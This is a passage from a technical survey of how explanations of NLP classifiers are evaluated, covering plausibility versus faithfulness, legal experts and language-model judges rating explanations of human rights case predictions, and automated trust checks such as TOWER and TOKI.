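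The raters agreed much more about a post on religious extremists, which four of them rated 4 and one rated 3. Its highlights included "extremists", "religion" and "terrorist", but also "if", "do", "my" and "who". The raters evidently tolerated several unrelated words when the important ones were also highlighted. As in the other study, they saw which words were highlighted but not their scores. They might have been less forgiving if they had seen the scores and "if" had the highest one.

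Researchers can also collect judgements without using marks. For *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowdworkers saw two copies of a film review with different sentences highlighted and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) describes a test in which workers see only the words a method ranks highest and assign a class. The method succeeds on a text if more workers choose the correct class than any other. Both designs can reward a method for choosing a good word that no annotator marked. However, the second can fail to penalise an irrelevant word, because workers who see "vermin" and "Tuesday" can ignore "Tuesday" and still choose the right class.

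None of these studies tested whether overlap can replace a reader's judgment. To do so, researchers would need to calculate overlap for individual explanations of correct predictions, show the same explanations with their scores to new readers, and compare the readers' judgments with the overlap.

### High overlap and low faithfulness

Recent evidence suggests that higher overlap sometimes comes with lower faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, includes experiments first published in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024). The experiments compare explanations that score single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. They test each kind with three attribution methods, two classifiers (BERT and BART) and two tasks, for twelve comparisons in all. Both tasks involve two texts,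 such as a claim and the evidence for it.

Phrases usually contain more words, so the experiments varied the number of items so that each kind of explanation covered the same number of distinct words. Single words scored best on comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons, pairs of words in the other five, and phrases in none, so deleting single words or pairs changed the prediction most often. But phrases and pairs overlapped more with human marks than single words did, and single words often overlapped less than a random selection.

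According to the thesis, phrases have low comprehensiveness because they contain extra words, which make them easier to read but often don't affect the prediction. People also tend to mark whole phrases. If an annotator marks "sent home" but only "sent" affects the prediction, a faithful list of single words will miss half of what the annotator marked.

This trade-off is mainly between formats, and a single-word explanation doesn't necessarily become less faithful as its overlap rises. The trade-off also concerns only one aspect of faithfulness, since phrases did best on sufficiency in seven of the twelve comparisons. Keeping only the highlighted phrases preserved the prediction more often than keeping the same number of single words.

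Chan and colleagues trained classifiers to depend on a chosen set of words in each film-review sentence. When they chose the words annotators marked, overlap with the human marks was perfect by definition (an AUPRC of 100 on their scale). When they chose the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, the AUPRC was only 48, barely above the 45 for random words. Yet the integrated-gradients words did better on both faithfulness tests. Keeping only those words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.25 for the human marks. Deleting them lowered it by 0.29, compared with 0.23, though the latter difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

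This is not surprising, because integrated gradients uses information from inside the classifier, which the annotators knew nothing about. But the result shows that the words people consider good reasons may not be the ones a classifier needs, even after training that encourages the classifier to rely on people's choices.

Explanations can overlap closely with the words annotators marked and also score well on faithfulness. DLM-FP, which Chan and colleagues trained for both, had an AUPRC of 86 and did at least as well as integrated gradients on both faithfulness tests. But Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a program that has learned to imitate human reasons can hide the strange reasons behind its predictions.

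The study of disagreeing annotators offers only weak evidence of a trade-off. Its English versions with a higher AUPRC tended to do somewhat worse on tests that weaken words in proportion to their scores instead of deleting them. AUPRC had a correlation of −0.28 with comprehensiveness, where high is good, and 0.57 with sufficiency, where low is good. In the Portuguese data, both correlations were close to zero. Each dataset had only about ten versions, too few for either result to be conclusive.

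Developers can now calculate all of these measures with one piece of software. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, present a toolkit that runs eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, and scores them on three properties:

| Property | What the toolkit measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How the prediction or the classifier's performance changes when the software weakens, drops or masks high-scoring words |
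| Plausibility | IoU-F1, token F1 and AUPRC against human marks |
| Complexity | Whether the scores are concentrated on a few words or spread over many |

HateXplain is one of its three built-in datasets. In a demonstration on film reviews, DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to the text with its response to a neutral baseline, was the most faithful method overall. SHAP was the most plausible, and integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations. Dhaini and colleagues advise users to choose a method based on the property that matters most to them.

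That is sensible if the user understands what each score measures. A developer looking for spurious correlations should give priority to faithfulness, because a method chosen for its overlap with human marks may be the one least likely to rank "Tuesday" first when the classifier relies on it. Dhaini and colleagues write that SHAP's scores show its explanations "align closely with human intuition", but the scores measure only overlap with the marks. Twenty people tested the toolkit, but they rated its usability and their satisfaction with it, not whether the explanations it ranked highest were the most convincing.

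## Human rights cases: lawyers and language models judge the same explanations

Few people are qualified to judge whether an explanation is convincing when the text is a court case. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a legal expert and three language models judged the same explanations of a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The expert rejected most of the explanations, including most of those from a method with good faithfulness scores. The language models agreed with the expert only slightly more often than expected by chance.

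### Passages instead of scored words

The classifier is LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text. It can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers split each case into chunks and combined the results. They used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The classifier's F1 score was 0.77 overall, 0.76 for cases about the right to a fair trial (Article 6), and 0.83 for cases about private and family life (Article 8).

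An earlier dataset had also labelled applications as "no violation" when the court declared them inadmissible and never decided them. Namazov and colleagues removed these and other mislabelled cases, which left only about a fifth of the dataset's "no violation" cases. A classifier trained on the original labels might have learned to spot inadmissible applications, and a lawyer would rightly reject inadmissibility as a reason for finding no violation.

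Both explanation methods select passages. A passage is either in the explanation or not, and the reader sees no scores.

- MaRC hides part of the text and adjusts what it hides until the visible part alone supports the classifier's prediction and the hidden part alone does not. It also encourages neighbouring words to stay together.
- ISR starts with scores for single tokens from seven methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. It adds up the scores over runs of at least five tokens and keeps the runs that score above average. For each case, it then picks the scoring method and passage length that do best on a measure of how much masking changes the prediction.

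A passage can provide context that a single word lacks, such as the "no more" before "problems". But people expect a passage to make sense, which they don't expect of a list of scored words.

### What the legal expert accepted

The researchers chose ten cases with a violation, five for each article, that were unfamiliar to both experts. Expert A read the facts without the court's conclusion and selected passages that supported a violation. Expert B then judged the passages from Expert A, MaRC and ISR for each case, which made 30 documents. Expert B saw only the passages, joined together, and answered two questions:

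- Support: taken together, do the passages support the conclusion that there was a violation?
- Sufficiency: do they contain more or less everything needed to infer that the violation occurred?

A team of four legal experts had worked out the guidelines on twelve other decisions.

| Source of the passages | Supportive | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| MaRC | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
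| ISR | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Sufficiency should be harder to achieve than support, but Expert B gave matching answers to the two questions for all 30 documents. Both questions probably measured whether the passages conveyed what had happened.

In two of the Article 8 cases, the passages from Expert A, MaRC and ISR all failed, perhaps because the facts don't make the violation clear. In the remaining cases, Expert B accepted all eight of Expert A's selections, three of MaRC's and one of ISR's, so the two hard cases don't explain the gap between Expert A and the two methods.

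The experts' main complaint was that they could not understand the extracted passages. They found nouns without verbs, parts of sentences without subjects, irrelevant dates, and clauses that broke off just before a key legal fact. Expert A had chosen fewer and longer passages (91, compared with 108 for ISR and 168 for MaRC), often whole paragraphs. Expert A had also kept the order of events, which matters in fair-trial cases because the complaint may be about delay. MaRC's passages were hard to understand even though MaRC selected more text in total than Expert A (5,183 tokens to 3,959).

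A clause without its verb may still come from the most relevant sentence in the case, so objecting to it differs from objecting to a top-ranked word like "Tuesday", which may be unrelated to the outcome. The guidelines included separate labels for irrelevant and incomplete passages, which could have shown how common each fault was. The researchers left those labels out of their analysis because they did not find them informative enough.

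The formatting may also have influenced Expert B. In the published examples, Expert A's passages look like normal text, while the extracted ones are in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and a placeholder for characters the software didn't recognise. Expert B could probably tell which passages a person had chosen. Tidier formatting might have helped in borderline cases, but not with fragments such as "in moscow . 9 . on 10", which ISR selected from a case about a disputed flat and Expert B called random words.

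### Why the faithfulness scores looked better

Namazov and colleagues measured faithfulness with normalised versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use a blank text as the baseline:

S = 1 − confidence lost when only the passages remain

normalised sufficiency = (S − S for a blank text) ÷ (1 − S for a blank text)

Suppose the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 for the passages alone and 0.50 for a blank text. S is then 0.90 for the passages and 0.60 for the blank text, so normalised sufficiency is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If removing the passages lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70, the drop is 0.20 out of a possible 0.40, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50.

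The researchers also calculated the classifier's F1 score with only the passages and with everything except the passages. A good explanation should have high values in the first three columns and a low value in the last:

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 with only the passages | F1 without the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
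| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has by far the best faithfulness scores, yet Expert B rejected seven of its ten selections. Both results can hold because "sufficient" has two meanings. The automatic test measures whether the passages are enough for the classifier to keep its prediction, while Expert B judged whether they were enough for a lawyer to infer a violation. If the classifier had learned that a certain type of proceedings usually ends in a violation, a few words naming the proceedings could be enough for the classifier but not for a lawyer.

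MaRC also has an advantage on the automatic tests because it searches for passages that meet much the same criteria. Its results are less impressive on F1, which compares predictions with the court's decisions instead of measuring the classifier's confidence. Given only MaRC's passages, the classifier had an F1 of 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random scoring.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. The ISR rejections are weak evidence for this because ISR's sufficiency is barely above random, so Expert B may have rejected passages that the classifier didn't rely on. The MaRC rejections are better evidence, but there are only seven, and in two of them Expert A's passages failed as well. The conclusion also depends on the classifier having predicted a violation in these cases. If it predicted none, MaRC would have selected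 evidence of no violation instead.

### Three language models judge the same passages

Expert judgement is expensive (the study of ten cases cost thousands of euros), so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could judge the explanations instead. They used Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and SaulLM-7B, which is trained for law. Each model received the text of the article and the passages and answered at three randomness settings, and the researchers used the majority answer. In a second version, the prompt also included Expert B's assessments of four other documents about the same article.

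The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For example, when Llama was given no examples, it agreed with Expert B on sufficiency for 21 of the 30 documents, or 70%. Expert B called 40% of the documents sufficient, and Llama called 10% sufficient. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "sufficient" 4% of the time and "insufficient" 54% of the time, for a chance agreement of 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.29. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as judges, gives the usual label for values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair".

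| Model | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples | Support, no examples | Support, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SaulLM | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

(The SaulLM and Mistral figures for sufficiency with examples are calculated from the published verdicts.)

Even the best of these results could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.29 runs from 0.00 to 0.57, and the one for SaulLM's 0.23 runs from −0.10 to 0.54. Namazov and colleagues warn that 30 documents give limited statistical power. The documents also come from only ten cases, so they are not 30 independent tests.

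Llama's 0.29 is less encouraging than it looks, because Llama agreed with Expert B mostly by rejecting explanations and missed most of those Expert B accepted. It called all 20 of the MaRC and ISR selections insufficient, and Expert B did the same for 16 of them. Of the eight selections by Expert A that Expert B accepted, Llama accepted only three and Mistral accepted none.

Including Expert B's assessments as examples changed the answers but did not make them more accurate. On support, Llama accepted 10 documents without the examples and 22 with them, but its kappa stayed almost the same.

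The researchers' other reason for distrusting the results is that the models were inconsistent. Without examples, SaulLM gave different answers on support and sufficiency for 14 documents, and Mistral did for 15. Some of these differences are reasonable, since passages can support a conclusion without being enough to establish it, but SaulLM called five selections sufficient but not supportive. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it asked whether the passages were sufficient to decide on a violation, and a text could be enough to decide that there was none. The models also agreed poorly with each other, with kappa mostly below 0.25.

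A model and the expert may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In the case about the flat, Expert B rejected ISR's fragments because they made no sense. Llama rejected them because they didn't mention a public authority interfering with family life. When it had examples, Llama turned the fragments into a story in which the first applicant sold the flat and later died, although in the fragments the person who died has the initial M. Both of Llama's answers count as agreement with the expert.

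### Ratings of explanations for a flower classifier

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation*, compared language models with a larger group of people, using a classifier of flowers rather than text. The classifier, a small neural network, used four measurements of an iris to decide which of two species it was. Thirty-eight people saw six flowers under three conditions: with a LIME explanation, with similar flowers from the training data, or with no explanation. They guessed the species and rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did the same tasks 38 times each.

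People and models all gave lower ratings when there was no explanation, which is an easy distinction to make. Every explanation they saw pointed to the correct species, so the models never had to recognise a bad explanation. GPT-4o rated the two kinds of explanation differently on all five scales, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any of them.

Running a model 38 times also shows only how consistent that model is, not how much 38 readers would differ. Wang and colleagues used the F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within each condition. For understandability, F was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o, so the model's answers evidently hardly varied within each condition.

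People guessed the species more accurately with an explanation than without one, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, so that accuracy could not be used to judge whether an explanation was useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can help assess explanations but can't yet replace human judges.

### Predicting an answer is a different test

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a language model a task with a checkable answer. Three smaller models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a question and one model's answer, then predicted how that model would answer another question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct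 predictions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A word can be a plausible explanation but useless for this test. When a model correctly named Arthur Woolf as the holder of an 1805 engine patent, the highest-scoring word was "Arthur". Few readers would object to that word, but it doesn't help them predict how the model will answer a different question. An implausible word can also be useful, as with the actor's name that made no sense as a reason for "positive" but revealed the classifier's prediction.

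A better prediction doesn't necessarily mean the explanation revealed the model's reasons. Hong and Roth's published prompts contain the questions, the answer and the explanation, but not the Wikipedia passage. If the judge never saw the passage, a quoted sentence could help just by supplying facts needed for the second question. Randomly chosen sentences added 4.5 points for Llama-3, so the high-scoring sentences did contain something more. But Llama-3's written reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage.

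The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the highest-scoring sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama-3. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found that explanations mainly made the judge answer more often. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 answered 61% of the time without an explanation and 76% with one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 73% to 77%.

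Hong and Roth note that predicting behaviour is only one aspect of an explanation's quality, and that it is unclear how closely a language model's predictions match those of human readers. Good performance on this task does not show that a language model can judge which explanations people would accept.

### What a language-model judge would have to show

The first requirement is a human baseline. A kappa of 0.6 would be poor if readers agreed with each other at 0.8, as they did on average in the data behind *Judge's Verdict*, but excellent if they agreed at 0.5. Lay annotators often mark different words in the same hateful post, and lawyers may also disagree about explanations. With only Expert B's verdicts, we can't tell whether a second lawyer would have agreed with them more than Llama did.

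Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it then significantly beats at least half of the annotators.

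The test requires the same people to label every example, which is difficult when experts have little time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how agreement changes over many random samples. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, and agreement may fall by 0.04. The model passes only if the data rule out a larger loss with 95% confidence.

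A fair test on human rights cases might need three lawyers to judge each of 100 explanations, since about 100 items are often enough. The lawyers would also have to agree with each other reasonably well. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is very low. The five people who rated highlighted film-review sentences for Chan and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.16.

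Results from other tasks can't replace such a test. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and the outcome depended heavily on the dataset. With the best of several prompts for each dataset, Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the model that judged the human rights cases, passed on 2 of 12. A stronger model might therefore agree much better with Expert B, but none of these datasets contains attribution explanations.

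Agreement also depends on the question asked. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the kappa between language-model judges and people was 0.86 for one measure of accuracy and 0.75 for the quality of descriptions. It was 0.48 for the soundness of plans to check an explanation, and people also agreed less with each other on this question. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found high agreement on whether explanations of software failures identified causes, but less on whether they were brief enough. Asking whether an explanation is plausible is closer to the vaguer questions in these studies, on which agreement was lower.

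For attribution explanations, the test set would need enough good and bad examples to reveal when a judge gives nearly always the same answer. It should also include pairs with the same words but different scores, to check whether the model's judgment changes when a reader's does. The human rights documents could not test this because they showed no scores.

Passing the test would show only that the model judges like the readers in it, including their mistakes, as BART did with single words in product reviews. Omar and colleagues also found in simulations that a model could pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups with different views. If most annotators were laypeople and a few were lawyers, a model could pass without judging the explanations as a lawyer would.

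## TOWER and TOKI: automated checks built on related and unrelated words

A program can also judge an explanation without a language model, by measuring how close each important word is in meaning to the predicted class and applying a fixed rule to the results. TOWER, from 2024, and its successor TOKI both work this way. They come from the software-testing researchers who labelled individual predictions as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and they apply the same hypothesis, that a correct prediction deserves trust if the words in its explanation are related to the class. Such a check takes little enough computation to run on every prediction a classifier makes.

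### How TOWER decides whether a word fits

TOWER relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from large amounts of text and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "dull" is (4, 3) and "boring" is (3, 4), each has length 5, and their similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. If "Tuesday" is (−3, 4), its similarity to "dull" is 0.

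TOWER compares each word in an explanation with the name of the predicted class. The researchers used 64,000 pairs of words to set thresholds for how similar two words must be to count as related. They tried three rules for turning the similarities into a verdict, which are easiest to follow with an invented explanation of why a classifier called a book review negative:

| Word | Importance score | Similarity to the class |
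|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| back | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| anything | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| through | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Suppose that a word needs a similarity of 0.30 to count as related, so only "slow" does.

- The average rule takes the mean similarity, which is 0.18 here. If the mean also has to reach 0.30, the rule rejects the explanation.
- Plurality counts words. One is related and four are not, so it rejects the explanation.
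- Sufficiency accepts the explanation because "slow" is related.

This explanation would still fail the plurality check if "slow" had a score of 0.90, and it would still pass the sufficiency check if the score were 0.01. Yet people who judged explanations reportedly paid attention to the scores.

### TOWER detects noisy training data but not what people reject

To choose TOWER's settings without human labels, the researchers trained classifiers on deliberately noisy data, which should make a classifier rely on worse reasons. Trustworthiness as measured by TOWER did fall as the noise increased.

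TOWER did poorly against the researchers' own labels. Its precision on untrustworthy predictions was 0.14 and its recall was 0.48. It found ten of the 21 untrustworthy predictions in the set and wrongly flagged about 60 others. Flagging the same number of predictions at random would have found about five of the untrustworthy ones.

The two results are compatible. Across thousands of predictions, a check can flag more when more are untrustworthy, yet still be wrong about most of those it flags. At the rates above, TOWER would flag about 23% of predictions from a classifier with 7% untrustworthy predictions, and about 34% from one with 50%. A developer who compared the totals would notice the difference, but about six out of seven warnings for the 7% classifier would be false.

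The class names cause part of the problem. "Positive" and "negative" tend to have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts ("a positive review", "a negative review"), and both words also appear in texts about medical tests and electric charge. "Negative" may therefore be at least as close to "positive" as "superb" is. A name like "Christianity" works better because many words that a reader would accept as evidence for that class, such as "church", have embeddings similar to that of the name.

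Opposites also cause trouble, because the definition of relatedness deliberately includes them. If a classifier gives "wonderful" a high score as evidence for "negative", a reader would want to know why, but a check that accepts opposites would not flag the score.

### TOKI adds keywords and importance scores

TOKI, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues presented together with their benchmark of 8,000 labels, deals with the class names by finding a set of keywords for each class:

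1. It builds a pool of candidate words for the class.
2. It clusters the pool, so that words with similar embeddings end up together. A threshold determines how similar they have to be.
3. It selects keywords from the clusters.
4. It compares the words in an explanation with the keywords, sorts them into related and unrelated, and adds up the scores on each side.

The last step can be written as:

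R = sum of the importance scores of the related words

U = sum of the importance scores of the unrelated words

The prediction is trustworthy if R is greater than U. With keywords such as "boring" and "disappointing", TOKI would be much more likely than TOWER to recognise "slow" as a reason for "negative". If it does, R in the invented explanation is 0.40 and U is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.30, so TOKI accepts the prediction. Sufficiency also accepted it, but plurality did not.

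This seems closer to how a reader would react, since "slow" has more than three times the score of any other word. But the result depends on how many words the explanation lists. If it listed ten words instead of five, and the five added words were unrelated and scored 0.025 each, U would rise to 0.425 and TOKI would reject the same prediction. TOKI counts such low-scoring words, but the raters of software issue reports disagreed about whether they should count.

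Adding up the scores can also hide a single bad word. If "Tuesday" scores 0.50, "dull" 0.30 and "slow" 0.25, R is 0.55 and TOKI accepts the prediction, even though a reader would object to "Tuesday", the top-ranked word.

If a keyword list included a shortcut, TOKI would always count that word as related to the topic. For example, if the cryptography list included "sternlight", TOKI would count a frequent poster's surname as evidence of the topic.

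### The results on 245 direct verdicts

The best test of TOKI uses the 245 direct verdicts on explanations with scores. TOKI's accuracy on them is 0.922, the same as that of a program that always answers "trustworthy", because 226 of the 245 predictions are trustworthy.

The two would be very different to use, however. TOKI's results work out to roughly these counts:

| | People said untrustworthy | People said trustworthy |
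|---|---|---|
| TOKI said untrustworthy | 14 | 14 |
| TOKI said trustworthy | 5 | 212 |

TOKI and the constant answer each make 19 mistakes, but TOKI finds about 14 of the 19 bad cases, while the constant answer finds none. Cohen's kappa is about 0.55 for TOKI and 0 for the constant answer. Accuracy is the wrong measure when 92% of the cases belong to one class.

These counts are also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 88% for the share of bad cases that TOKI finds, and about 33% to 67% for its precision, the share of its warnings that are right. TOKI looks better than TOWER, with a precision of 0.50 instead of 0.14, but different people labelled the two sets and TOWER was not tested on these 245 predictions.

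Nguyen Tung and colleagues also ran a version of TOKI without keywords, which is the right comparison for measuring what the keywords contribute. But with only 19 bad cases, a single verdict changes the share of them that TOKI finds by about five percentage points, so a modest difference between the versions on these predictions would mean little.

The researchers tuned the clustering threshold on the benchmark itself, so TOKI would probably do somewhat worse on new predictions. The abstract also reports that TOKI's accuracy is 142% higher than that of a check based on the classifier's confidence, but the accuracies in the results average about 0.92 for TOKI and 0.77 for the confidence check, a gain of about 19%.

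The rest of the benchmark can't show how well TOKI reproduces people's judgements. Most of the labels there come from marked words, so TOKI may do well because it recognises the kinds of words people mark.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Confidence is the obvious alternative to TOKI because every classifier already calculates a probability for its prediction. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that confidence could not separate trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones.

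There is good reason to expect this, because a shortcut that works in the training data makes a classifier more confident. The Amazon classifier had almost complete confidence in its prediction for the review of the slow book, although that prediction depended on words such as "back" and "through". A developer who checked only low-confidence predictions would have missed that review.

The benchmark also contains only correct predictions. This removes the cases in which confidence is most useful, since low confidence mainly signals that a prediction may be wrong. A developer who wants to find mistakes as well as bad reasons should look at both confidence and the plausibility of the explanation, because either can be high when the other is low.

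### Scores that change with the method

TOKI evaluates a list of scores without examining the classifier, so if the scores are wrong, its result describes reasons the classifier never used. Eshuijs and colleagues published the top-scoring words for some negative film reviews that had no planted name. Their own method ranked "bless" first in one review and "director" first in another, and LIME ranked "then" first in one of its explanations. A related-word check would probably treat "bless" and "then" differently, and a developer could not tell from either list whether the difference came from the classifier or the method.

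Small changes to the text can also change the explanation. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) tested explanations of six models on three datasets after edits such as swapping or deleting words and translating the text into another language and back. Explanations of large language models such as Llama and Qwen flipped 73% less often than those of BERT and RoBERTa, and larger models had more stable explanations. TOKI's results for a BERT classifier may therefore change after edits that a reader would hardly notice. They might be steadier for a newer model, though a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

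One possible cause of bad scores is that LIME deletes words at random, which leaves fragments that no one would write. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to them. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model fill the gaps instead. For each of 20 versions of a text, the software keeps a chosen set of words unchanged and prompts the model to replace the others, half the time to preserve the class and half the time to change it. A linear model then produces the scores, as in LIME.

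The evaluation used 150 correctly classified texts and compared the method's scores with words that people had marked. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5. On film reviews, the new method reached 0.68, integrated gradients 0.67, and LIME about 0.51 (calculated from the new method's reported 34% gain over LIME).

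Mihaila and colleagues report a score of 0.60 on sentences with grammatical errors, a gain of 135% over LIME, which puts LIME at about 0.25. That is so far below chance that reversing LIME's ranking would give about 0.75 and beat the new method. LIME evidently did something systematic on these sentences, and until someone explains it, the size of the gain is weak evidence of the value of fluent text.

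The larger difficulty is that agreement with marked words measures plausibility. The language model is also instructed to replace words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words, when it tries to change the class, so the versions given to the classifier depend partly on which words the language model treats as important. If a developer used these scores in TOKI, more predictions would probably pass, but this could be either because the scores had become more accurate or only because they were closer to what people expect.

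### Words that need their sentence

The TOKI paper recognises that a word's relatedness depends on context. But a check that compares the word's embedding with a list of keywords classifies the word the same way in every context.

One of the reviews that Eshuijs and colleagues published ends with "Rating: 4/10", and their method gave "10" a score of 0.869, far above the top scores in most of their other examples. Anyone who reads the whole review will understand why, but a program given only "10" would find it no more related to "negative" than to "positive", and its high score would outweigh all the related words in the list. A program can also misjudge "problems" in "no more problems", because the word alone suggests a negative opinion while the phrase is positive.

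Errors also occur in the other direction. A complaint that an actor is "no good" contains "good", a word closely related to the class names of a sentiment classifier. If the explanation ranks "good" as the top reason for "negative", TOKI would accept it whether the classifier had understood the phrase or had learned something strange about the word.

A language model could judge each word in the context of its sentence, but the results with human rights cases show that its output would also need to be checked against readers' judgments. Comparing phrases instead of words might solve part of the problem with fewer resources.

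### Good clues that have nothing to do with the class name

Even with perfect scores and full context, TOKI would reproduce the judgement of a reader who expects a good explanation to use words related to the class. That expectation works for topics and sentiment, where a text about hockey, for example, tends to contain hockey words, but it fails when the class is a fact about the writer.

Qu and colleagues selected 30 words from the Chicago hotel reviews. Words such as "towels", "husband", "food" and "recently" indicated a fake review, while "floor", "street" and "Michigan" indicated a genuine one. None of these words is related in meaning to "deceptive" or "genuine". A classifier that used single words had an F1 score of 0.88, while four language models that classified the reviews without help averaged 0.48. A check for words related to the class names would reject nearly all of the single-word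 classifier's correct predictions.

The check could still work if the keyword list included "towels" and "husband". But it would then confirm only that the classifier uses the words it usually uses, and a shortcut would pass as easily as a real sign of deception.

The opposite failure is more worrying in content moderation. Words for religious or ethnic groups are closely related to hate speech because hateful posts often mention such groups. A filter that calls a comment toxic because it names a group has a serious fault, but an explanation that reveals this fault could easily pass a test of relatedness.

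### Choosing which predictions to review

Reviewers could still use TOKI to decide which explanations to read first. On the 245 labelled predictions, a reviewer who read only the 28 flagged explanations would have found about 14 of the 19 bad ones, compared with about two from reading 28 at random. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also report that TOKI's warnings helped them find texts on which small edits fool a classifier.

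How much reviewers would gain elsewhere depends on how common bad explanations are. This table applies TOKI's rates to 1,000 correct predictions:

| Untrustworthy predictions | Found by TOKI | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 15 | 61 | 20% |
| 80 (8%) | 59 | 57 | 51% |
| 300 (30%) | 221 | 43 | 84% |

At 2%, a reviewer would dismiss four out of five warnings and might soon stop reading them carefully. At 30%, the developer hardly needs a check on individual predictions, because a small random sample would show that the classifier has a problem.

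The calculation covers only correct predictions, and the benchmark contains no wrong ones. On new texts, nobody knows which predictions are correct, so TOKI would also have to be applied to wrong ones. It would miss the mistakes that come with related words, such as "comfortably" in the complaint about kitchen tongs.

A warning should therefore lead to an experiment, such as replacing the odd word, before anyone changes the classifier. Deleting every flagged word would remove some of the classifier's best clues along with its shortcuts.

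### UNMASK tests patterns instead of judging words

The closest later program, UNMASK by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates much of that experiment. It looks for shortcuts across a whole classifier and does not assess single predictions. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any text, e.g., whether the second of two sentences contains "never". The software checks that the pattern goes with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning, and the software measures how far the classifier's probability falls.

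TOKI lacks the last step, which is checking whether the classifier relies on the pattern. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair was a contradiction were about ten times as high if the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on that pattern. A reader or a related-word check could still have assessed whether those words were good reasons, even though the classifiers weren't using them that way.

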